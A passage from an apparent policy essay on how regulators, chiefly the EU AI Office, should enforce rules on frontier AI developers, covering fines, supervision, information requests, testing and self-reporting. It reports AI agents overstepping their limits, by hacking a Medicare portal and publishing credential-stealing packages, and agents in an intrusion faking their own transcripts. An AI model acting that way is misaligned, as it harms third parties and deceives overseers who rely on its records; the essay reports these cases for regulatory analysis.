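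Having few firms also means having little data. *Building Better Compliance*, a law review article, reports that nobody in the United States routinely collects data on corporate compliance across industries, so enforcement relies heavily on hunches. Researchers can sometimes collect enough data themselves where there are many firms, but they could not do so with six companies. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing-home sector and compared their answers with official compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that firms comply more when they expect detection, and none for the idea that the certainty or severity of punishment makes a difference. That fits poorly with Becker's model, though nursing-home regulators had a narrow range of sanctions and the result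 is little guide to the effect of fines in the billions.

Suppose there are five developers, each with a 40% chance of a serious breach in any year, and a new warning policy halves that to 20%. The expected number of breaches falls from two a year to one, but there is still a 26% chance of two or more in the policy's first year, which would make it look like a failure. If the policy had no effect, there would be a 34% chance that it appeared to work, with one breach or none. The regulator will learn more from studying individual cases and near misses closely than from counting breaches.

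Ford (2013), in *Prospects for scalability*, asks whether responsive regulation can work in large, complex settings. She notes that Ayres and Braithwaite's theory depends on a direct, personal relationship between regulator and firm, and on a task small enough to manage. After the financial crisis, regulators of global banks could not assume they had either, and Ford concludes that they need to add other regulatory tools to responsive regulation.

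Frontier AI seems to satisfy her first condition better than banking does, because there are few enough firms for a small group of officials to know them. It doesn't satisfy the second, because an inspector can walk round a nursing home in an afternoon, while a developer may have several models in use by millions of people and more running inside the company.

### What a large fine does to legal budgets

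The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press. Of these, 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in a competition matter, which an EU official put at 0.22% of the company's annual revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. That implies revenue of about €400 billion a year, or nearly €12 billion for each member of the AI Office's regulation and compliance team. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, gives an early budget for the AI Office of €46.5 million, about what Google takes in each hour.

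The gap matters most when a firm decides how much to spend contesting a penalty. Suppose the Commission proposes a €600 million fine. The more the firm spends on lawyers and technical experts, the less likely a court is to uphold the fine, though each extra euro helps less than the last.

| Spending on the defence | Chance the fine survives | Expected fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
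| €5 million | 80% | €480 million | €485 million |
| €25 million | 70% | €420 million | €445 million |
| €50 million | 65% | €390 million | €440 million |
| €75 million | 63% | €378 million | €453 million |

The firm does best by spending €50 million. Each percentage point off its chance of losing is worth €6 million, so it should keep spending as long as a point costs less than that. Raising spending from €25 million to €50 million cuts the chance by five points at €5 million each, but raising it to €75 million cuts only two more, at €12.5 million each. If the fine were €20 million, a point would be worth only €200,000 and the firm wouldn't spend more than the amount in the first row.

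A regulator can't match the firm's spending. Its budget is fixed, it doesn't normally keep the fines it collects, and every expert it assigns to this case has to be taken off another. In this example, the firm's defence costs more than the AI Office's entire early budget. A real firm might spend even more, because a defeat would set a precedent for its later models.

This affects what the two sides will settle for. If the firm fights, it expects to lose €440 million including costs, so it should accept any settlement below that. The Commission expects to collect €390 million, so if the case costs it €5 million to run, it should refuse anything under €385 million. A settlement halfway between these limits would be about €413 million.

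Suppose the case would also tie up ten of the 34 compliance staff for three years, and the Commission values the work they would otherwise have done at €100 million. The minimum it would accept falls to €285 million, and the midpoint falls to about €363 million. The regulator's staff shortage saves the firm €50 million, even though the firm's legal arguments are no stronger.

Delay can help the firm even more. If the appeal takes four years and the firm can earn 10% a year on money it hasn't yet paid, an expected fine of €390 million costs it only €266 million in today's money. Charging interest on the unpaid fine would remove most of this advantage.

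Overall, the resource gap favours settling most cases, but the terms will be poor unless firms believe the regulator can take some to court. Touzet advises concentrating the enforcement staff, whom she puts at only about 35, on the few providers with the most capable models. Choosing breaches that are easy to prove would also help, because an expensive legal team has far more room to contest whether a risk assessment was adequate than whether a report was three weeks late.

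### Sanctions too big to use

Withdrawing a model is the harshest measure in the EU's enforcement pyramid, but it is hard to threaten convincingly. Hospitals, banks and software companies may have built their own products on the model. A regulator that withdrew it over anything short of an emergency would face complaints from people who had done nothing wrong. The developer knows this, just as the television station did in Ayres and Braithwaite's example.

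American prosecutors have a similar problem with big companies, which the law professor Brandon Garrett examined in his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014). A criminal conviction can destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later. Prosecutors often prefer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges, suspend them, and drop them if the company pays and reforms. Garrett's main criticism is that many agreements were lenient, prosecutors did too little to check that the promised reforms happened, and the individuals responsible often escaped charges.

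The penalties in such settlements may be far too low. Prosecutors normally use settlements or deferred prosecutions to impose sanctions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* cites a study suggesting that these sanctions might be only one-ninth of the optimal level, given how rarely the authorities detect bribery. This fits Garrett's worry, but it doesn't prove that prosecutors were lenient because of the companies' size.

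The obvious remedy is a set of smaller restrictions that the regulator could actually impose. For a frontier model, it could make the developer:

- stop accepting new customers, while existing ones keep their access;
- switch off a dangerous function, such as letting the model operate other computers unsupervised;
- limit certain capabilities to vetted users;
- hold back its next model until it has corrected the breach.

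Holding back the next model is probably the most credible of these threats. Nobody depends on a model that hasn't launched, so the public loses relatively little, while the developer may lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors. The main weakness is that the firm could keep using the model internally, where it might still be dangerous.

A regulator could also make the threat of withdrawal more believable by requiring developers to keep the previous model available, so that customers have something to switch to. Because these firms are so large, regulators should enforce harder in the middle of the pyramid, where they can follow through, and threaten total withdrawal less often.

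### The compliance trap

Large firms can also appeal to politicians. *The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker, 2006) examines how Australia's competition regulator enforced the law against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Fines alone often failed to make businesses committed to the law because they didn't address whether businesses thought cartels were wrong. The regulator could do better by combining penalties with moral criticism.

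This worked only if politicians also treated cartels as a serious wrong, and in Australia many did not. Without that political support, businesses were likely to see the criticism as unfair, which weakened their long-term compliance, and big companies were likely to lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. Parker calls this situation the compliance trap and expects most regulators in it to avoid conflict by enforcing the law softly and ineffectively.

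The EU's dispute with Google in 2026 showed how far political protection can go. On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its app store. These were its first penalties against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant online platforms. The Commission acted even though new US tariffs were looming, Euronews reported in *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump ostrzega UE. "Zapłaci bardzo wysoką cenę"*.

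The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, criticised the decision the same day. A day later, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* reported that he promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets Washington impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers discriminatory. TVN24 reported that he also said the fines would be completely withdrawn.

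The fine provoked a tariff threat even though it equalled only about 19 hours of Google's revenue and the law allowed one some 45 times larger. Keeping fines small is therefore not much protection against such threats.

The threat also puts the cost on people outside the dispute. The United States had lowered its duties on European cars under a trade framework agreed in 2025, and The Straits Times described the dispute as a test of that deal. A carmaker that stands to lose its lower tariff has reason to lobby against a fine on an American technology company. The AI Office could come under the same pressure, since most of the firms it supervises are American. Its powers to investigate and fine them took effect ten days after the Google decision.

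Parker's case differed in that the political resistance she described came from within Australia, but the temptation for the regulator to back down is similar. If the Commission did so, it would become the always-flexible agency that Scholz warned about, and every American developer would learn that appealing to Washington helps more than having a good compliance team.

Political protection therefore pushes the regulator to enforce leniently, but giving in makes the problem worse. The regulator would do better to choose early cases that an ordinary person would recognise as serious. A penalty for hiding a dangerous test result is easier to defend than one for incomplete documentation. Holding the French developer Mistral AI to the same standards would also help the Commission answer the charge that it is targeting American companies.

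### Dependence and capture

Regulators depend on developers for expertise as well as information, because the people who understand a model best often work for its developer or may want to work there. Hacker and colleagues expect competition for talent, movement of staff between regulators and industry, and information gaps to remain serious obstacles to regulating the providers of general-purpose models. They point out that European data protection law was long under-enforced against big technology companies.

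The resulting danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees above those of the public. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture, such as an official going easy on a firm that might offer them a job, from cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the firm's staff do.

Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) examined capture among Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems firms had in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Hoping for a future job in the industry, rather than having held one, predicted the other two forms.

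However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' career histories explained much of how tough their enforcement was in practice. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mainly on the situation, and they criticised blanket restrictions on moving between industry and regulator.

This is mildly reassuring, but may not apply to frontier AI. An Australian inspector looking for a job had many nursing homes to choose from. An AI safety specialist at the AI Office might have only five or six likely employers, all of them under investigation at some point and able to pay much more. Regulators will also find it hard to avoid hiring from industry when so few people have the skills.

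Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as repeated contact and regulatory discretion, also help the firm capture the regulator. Standard remedies for capture, such as rotating staff and limiting discretion, make cooperation harder.

They modelled capture as a regulator that cares partly about the firm's payoff. Let α be the weight it gives to the firm and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own payoff, and suppose that both sides have the illustrative payoffs used earlier for Scholz's game (5, 3, 1 and 0). When a firm evades, strict enforcement raises the regulator's own payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the firm's from 5 to 1. In a single round, the regulator's net gain from punishing is:

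(1 − α) × 1 − α × 4 = 1 − 5α

If the regulator gives sympathy for the firm a weight above 0.2, which is fairly small, it would rather let the firm off than punish it for cheating.

Sympathy can also help, because it discourages the regulator from being needlessly strict with a firm that complies. Such strictness would raise the regulator's payoff from 3 to 5 and cut the firm's from 3 to 0. A regulator that puts weight α on the firm's payoff and 1 − α on its own would therefore gain 2 − 5α from it. At α = 0.25, sympathy is too weak to remove the temptation to be harsh with honest firms, but strong enough that the regulator no longer wants to punish cheats.

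If the temptation payoff were only 3.5, a regulator with the same weight would treat honest firms fairly and still punish cheats. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite say that some forms of capture are desirable. But a race between developers raises the temptation payoff, so it is unwise to count on capture being harmless in frontier AI.

One remedy, tripartism, gives public interest groups a role alongside the regulator and the firm. In the full version, the groups see the information the regulator has, join the negotiations and have standing to go to court if the regulator fails to act. They don't have to attend everything. While one of the two people who proposed tripartism ran Australia's federation of consumer organisations, the federation sat on only about 50 standards committees at a time. The standards body still told the federation about issues that affected consumers, because it expected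 the federation to find out anyway and cause trouble.

The AI Act contains a limited version of this. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Neither arrangement lets outsiders join the negotiations or gives them standing to sue over a breach the AI Office has ignored.

There are good reasons to be cautious about going further. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare. Somebody also has to decide which groups count as representing the public. A group with full access would see details of dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses, which developers and regulators both have good reason to keep secret.

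A sensible compromise would be to let a few security-cleared reviewers read the whole file and publish a dissent. Other groups could have the right to demand written reasons when the regulator drops a case. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason for harder enforcement in the sense that the regulator should have to explain leniency, which it can otherwise grant unnoticed.

### Allies inside the company

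People within large developers disagree about safety, and a safety team may want the regulator's help against its own executives, as the mine safety directors Braithwaite described did. Langevoort (2016) argues that corporate cultures resist simple fixes such as speeches about ethics by senior executives. He thinks a healthy compliance culture depends on a strong public voice to counter the company's beliefs about how it succeeds.

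At a frontier developer, one such belief might be that the company succeeds because it launches first. When the head of safety asks for three more weeks of testing, the sales team can estimate the lost revenue, but the head of safety can point only to a risk that may never materialise. If the regulator fined a competitor last year for skipping the same tests, the head of safety can use that fine to estimate what skipping them might cost the company.

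But enforcement can also weaken the safety team. If its frank memos become the main evidence in a case against the company, lawyers will tell staff to write fewer of them. When setting a penalty, the regulator should therefore count a written warning against the company if executives ignored it and in the company's favour if they acted on it. It should also not treat a developer that records its doubts more harshly than one that never looked for problems. Divisions inside firms are a reason to be hard on executives who overrule safety staff and fairly gentle with a company whose own people found the problem.

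### Rivals

Competition makes unequal treatment harmful. If one developer launches a month early and goes unpunished, it gains customers at the expense of companies that finished their tests. Those companies will question whether finishing them was worthwhile. This is the sucker's payoff from tit for tat again, but here it results from the regulator's leniency towards a competitor.

Hacker and colleagues note that law-abiding companies have an incentive to stop competitors gaining an unfair advantage by ignoring the rules. They were writing about businesses that build products on AI models, but the point should hold for the models' developers too. Rivals can also be useful informants, because they know roughly how long a proper evaluation takes and may notice when a competitor couldn't have done one. But they have a reason to exaggerate, so regulators should investigate a rival's tip rather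 than treat it as proof.

Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice, which makes this problem more immediate. If the AI Office spent its time checking signatories against their detailed commitments and left Meta alone because its case was harder to assess, it would reward Meta for not signing.

Regulators can treat firms equally and still give them different penalties. A developer that reports its own breach should get a smaller penalty than one that hides it, as long as everyone knows the discount in advance. When several firms may have the same fault, the regulator can examine all of them at once, which leaves less room for complaints about favouritism. Overall, competition between the firms is a reason for tougher enforcement, because a concession to one immediately harms the others.

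### The case for continuous supervision

Regulators can respond to most of these difficulties only if they know what is happening inside the firms. Peter Wills of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise these firms as they supervise large banks. Wills defines supervision as the power to gather private information at any time, combined with discretion over how to respond. Officials can read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. Their responses can range from informal advice to delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

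Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a given amount of computing power, unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good safety practices among developers, and would get tougher if they found serious risks. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, except that the regulator could inspect a company without first suspecting a breach. The AI Office's existing power to evaluate models is narrower, because the Office can use it only when the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk.

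In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where it could meet an objective that no other approach can, and where that objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI qualifies.

Timing is one of the stronger arguments for regulating the company and not just its products. Developers concentrate their safety tests around product launches, but *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* expects the most serious future risks to come earlier, when companies use their most advanced models internally for AI research. A regulator that looks only at finished products would miss those risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour regulating the company over the individual model, partly because models change too quickly for legal definitions to keep up. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini,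 released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

The small number of firms makes supervision affordable. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people. The AI Office's compliance and safety teams have 72 people, and the proposed new posts would bring this to 110, though they also have plenty of other work. Financial regulators usually cover the cost of supervision by charging the firms a fee. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might have permanent desks in developers' offices, with independent third parties checking the firms' main claims. The LessWrong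 essay argues that physical presence is mostly unnecessary, except for close inspection of a model's internal workings, which is safer on the company's premises.

The opposing view is that supervision combines almost everything that encourages capture. Officials spend years with one company, rely on it to select the information they see, make many of their decisions in secret and have wide discretion over penalties. Wills acknowledges this danger and several others: supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions, companies may not know what they have to do to comply, overzealous officials could block useful products, and hackers would have a new target.

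Banking is only a partly encouraging precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that supervisors had concentrated on individual banks and neglected the risks that arose between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests and with examinations of the same issue across many banks.

Wills's proposed safeguards against capture include rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, examining one issue across all firms, dividing the work between overlapping agencies and appointing a devil's advocate. Some of these conflict with the research on cooperation. Rotation breaks up the long relationships that make supervision work. A waiting period of several years might deter specialists the regulator needs, and Makkai and Braithwaite's findings give it only weak support. Examining one issue across all firms has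 fewer disadvantages and also helps the regulator treat firms equally.

On balance, the case for supervising frontier developers is fairly strong, mainly because the alternative is a regulator that learns about problems after the public does. Supervisors' discretion still needs limits. If they had to give written reasons for delaying a launch, and the firm could appeal quickly, they would find it hard to keep treating firms with arbitrary severity. Appeals don't correct excessive leniency, since a company that has been let off won't complain. To guard against leniency, supervisors would also have to record their reasons for not acting and show them to someone independent of both them and the firm.

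## Establishing what happened before choosing a response

Few regulators have staff inside a developer's offices, so most begin with an incomplete account of what happened. Before choosing a response, a regulator needs to know which obligation is at issue, what the firm did and whether the danger continues. It doesn't need every document, and demanding them all on day one will mean months of reading and lead the firm to have its lawyers answer questions instead of its engineers. But if the regulator asks too casually, the firm will have time to alter its records.

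Regulators should start with the sources of information that take the least effort and are least intrusive, and go further only where those leave gaps. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets the AI Office request information and test models before formal proceedings begin.

### The firm's own report

A developer usually learns of an incident before anyone else, and the regulator spends almost nothing to obtain its report. The main weakness of self-reporting is that the developer decides whether it has to report.

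Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers:

- death or serious harm to health;
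- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a model that broke into another company's servers might not trigger the duty. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models a firm uses only internally.

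A firm can keep an incident from the regulator by reading its reporting duty narrowly. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

In California, even a qualifying incident may produce a report with little detail. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to require a follow-up, though LawAI notes that the state's Department of Justice has general investigative powers under other laws.

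### Whistleblowers and complaints

Insiders can reveal what a firm's report leaves out, such as a warning that executives ignored. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's three channels for outside information. The whistleblower tool is the most useful for frontier models. Employees and contractors can remain anonymous both when they report and when they answer officials' follow-up questions through its secure inbox.

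The second channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model. They must sign their complaint, explain why they qualify and give reasons, with evidence if they have it. A company that depends on a developer for access to its model may be reluctant to do this. The third channel, the general complaints tool, takes complaints about AI systems but not about the obligations of model providers. A member of the public who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests therefore has no dedicated form for reporting it.

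The main drawback of relying on whistleblowers is that the regulator has to check their claims, since an employee may have seen only part of the story or may have a grudge. Firms can also frustrate whistleblowing by limiting how many people see a sensitive document, which makes any leak easy to trace. If only four people received a risk assessment and the regulator asks for it by name, the firm will have four suspects. The regulator should instead ask for all risk assessments from that quarter, or send the same question to several developers.

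### Informal questions

A phone call to the safety team can clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon, and engineers often explain things more frankly when the regulator hasn't cited a law. But the firm also learns what the regulator is interested in, without being obliged by the call to answer or to keep its records.

The EU's rules on training data show how much informal questions can establish. Since August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five published summaries for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and gave four of them a passing grade. Small open-source teams had produced some of the good ones. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, and a lack of resources would not be a credible excuse for them.

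During that year the AI Office could only ask for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls its approach very cooperative. Some firms engaged with the Office and others ignored it, so it at least learned where it needed to use its formal powers.

An official who informally asks a developer for information should confirm the question and the answer by email the same day and set a deadline for anything outstanding. If the developer misses the deadline, the official should make a formal request.

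### Information requests

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. These requests can produce dated test results, risk assessments and records of who approved a launch. The AI Office's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

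A request for information can't be secret, because it must state its legal basis and purpose. It also takes staff time, because someone has to read and understand the answers. The firm can make this harder by answering a slightly different question or burying one important test result in thousands of pages.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Mondaq's date may have come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)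 reported that the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September.

The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal copyright questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received safety and security questions about how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

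A missing summary doesn't prove a breach, because the grace period for older models is still running. The regulator therefore also has to establish when each model came out.

#### Can the Commission fine a firm for ignoring a "simple" request?

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a firm may ignore a simple request, though it can face a fine for a misleading answer. Only a request by formal decision obliges it to reply. Mondaq describes the same two types of request for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

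Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows the European Commission to impose as large a fine for failing to comply with a request as for breaking the Act's other rules on models. The Act's wording therefore allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores a simple request, if the failure was intentional or negligent.

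In practice, the Commission will probably ask twice. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. Asking twice is also legally safer, because a company could argue that the word "simple" led it to believe that replying was optional. Article 91 requires the letter to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fine for failing to reply. The Commission could avoid this argument by dropping the word "simple" and stating in the first letter that a reply is compulsory.

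### Preserving the evidence

Routine deletion can destroy logs even when no one is acting in bad faith, so a regulator should secure the evidence no later than when it asks its first question.

The AI Office's power to order firms to keep documents does not cover models. The best substitute is to request copies of the most important records immediately, with a short deadline. In the same letter, the Office can ask how long the firm keeps its other records and whether it has suspended deletion. The firm could be fined for a false answer, though perhaps not for breaking a promise to keep the records.

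A regulator cannot realistically copy all of a developer's data. In October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for signs of agents misbehaving, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, the AI Office's early budget of €46.5 million would last roughly three months. A regulator therefore has to ask for a small part of the data, such as the logs from three particular days, the instructions given to the agents and a saved copy of the model as it was then.

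Records can also be false. LawAI reports that some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked their own transcripts. Network records that the agents could not edit, or logs from the organisation they attacked, are better evidence.

LawAI wants California to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The same rule would help in the EU, but investigative steps there can extend the five-year limit on fines to ten years in most cases, so the duty should last as long as the investigation.

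### Testing the model

Testing lets a regulator find out what a model can do without relying on the developer's word. It reveals much less about what the firm knew or did, so the regulator still needs documents. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it tests a model. Its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

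Articles 2 to 4 of the Implementing Regulation set out the details. The Commission can ask for several kinds of access, which answer different questions:

- An API, the connection that paying customers use, shows how the model behaves in public with its safeguards on.
- Model weights allow experts to run the model themselves and look for abilities that the safeguards hide.
- The hosting infrastructure shows whether the barriers around the model work.
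- Access to the system state lets experts inspect and change what is happening inside the system while they interact with the model.

The firm may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a firm can't provide access through a connection too slow to use. It can also require the firm to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the firm could use those logs to see the test questions and adjust the model to pass. But the logs also help a firm detect intruders, so the evaluators should keep their own secure record, which they will also need if the firm disputes the results.

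The Commission can appoint independent experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is useful because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked for a developer. The firm can object to an expert, and experts must keep the firm's secrets.

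Having experts test the model is the most burdensome way to get information. It takes scarce specialists away from other work, and handing over the weights creates another place where someone could steal them. A firm can refuse access and risk a fine. It could also update the model before the test, so that the experts examine a safer version than the one that caused the problem. A saved copy of the earlier version guards against this.

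### Rewarding firms that report themselves

The breach of an Australian government website shows why regulators need self-reports and how a report can go wrong. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and told the government on 10 September.

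Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct the delay in reporting the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at least 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 15 August. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until 19 September.

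Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. He now thinks it is better to inform them "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

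Self-reporting deserves a large reward because a firm that is unlikely to be caught may otherwise do better by staying silent. Suppose a firm made €10 million from a breach, and a regulator that discovered it would take that away and add a €50 million penalty. If the chance of discovery is 25%, staying silent costs the firm €15 million on average. Reporting the breach in return for an 80% discount on the penalty costs it €20 million. The discount would have to exceed 90% for reporting to cost less than silence.

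Few regulators could defend a discount that large for every firm. They could instead make concealment more expensive, for example by doubling the penalty for firms that hide a breach. Silence would then cost €27.5 million on average, and any discount above 65% would be enough. Better detection also raises the expected cost of concealment, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm can still face a fine for the underlying breach. LawAI discusses a stronger option, a "safe harbour" like aviation's, which protects people who report incidents from sanctions. It also suggests that the AI Office could go a little further than the code by announcing that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will mostly monitor rather than punish them.

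A full safe harbour would be too generous for frontier developers, because a firm could knowingly skip its tests, launch early, win customers and then report itself. The softer version, which gives some credit for self-reporting, is reasonable if the credit reduces only the punishment. The firm should still have to fix the problem and give up whatever it gained. It should get no credit if it broke the rule deliberately, left something important out of its report, or reported only what a journalist was about to publish.

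The discount should be larger the sooner a firm reports. Firms could send a short notice within a day or two, covering what happened and who might be affected, and fill in the details later. The regulator should promise not to punish honest mistakes in the first notice, since otherwise lawyers will hold it back until they have checked every line. By this standard, OpenAI would deserve substantial credit for disclosing the Medicare breach, but less than if it had not waited a month. Australia did not require firms to report such incidents, though its government is considering doing so.

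A firm can avoid a deadline that runs from discovery by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records. LawAI therefore recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The regulator also needs a reporting address that somebody watches at all hours.

### Signs that fact-finding has gone wrong

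Repeated extensions are the easiest sign of stalling to spot. Under the Implementing Regulation, a firm must ask for more time before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. One extension for a difficult question is normal, but a third for a document that already exists suggests that the firm is stalling, especially if it launches a new model in the meantime. The regulator can insist on getting existing documents on time and allow extra days only for analysis the firm must write from scratch.

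Another sign is an answer that doesn't match the question. If the regulator asks when outside testers finished their work and receives two pages on the firm's commitment to safety, the testers may not have finished. Numbered questions that ask for a date, a figure or a named document make evasion easier to spot.

Incomplete answers are harder to catch. In June 2023, the Commission sent a simple request for information to Eurofield, an artificial turf manufacturer, in a competition case. Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* reports that the Commission suspected the reply was incomplete only after comparing it with documents from dawn raids. It sent a binding request that October and eventually fined the company. Miotto's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation*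 puts the fine at €172,000. The AI Office's power to inspect premises covers AI systems rather than models, so when it investigates a model it will usually have to check answers against information from whistleblowers, business customers and outside evaluators.

The regulator is at fault when nobody follows up. On 11 October 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Seven weeks is not long for that many replies, but the Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are stalling. The long limitation period also puts little pressure on officials to finish. Before sending a request, the regulator should name an official to read the reply and set a date for deciding whether to close the matter, ask again, test the model or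 escalate.

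## Grading how serious a breach is

Once a regulator knows what a firm did, it has to decide how serious the breach is, and officials reading the same file may disagree. The agencies that oversee British workplaces, American nuclear plants and American airlines have dealt with this for years and have written procedures for deciding. None of these fits frontier AI exactly, but together they cover most of what an AI regulator would need.

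### Workplaces: how far the risk exceeds the standard

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law. Its inspectors can give advice, order a firm to fix a problem by a deadline (an improvement notice), stop a dangerous activity (a prohibition notice) or prosecute. According to HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, inspectors use the model as a guide when choosing among these options, not as a strict set of rules.

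In the version HSE amended in October 2013, the inspector first checks whether anyone is at risk of serious injury. If so, removing that danger comes before any grading.

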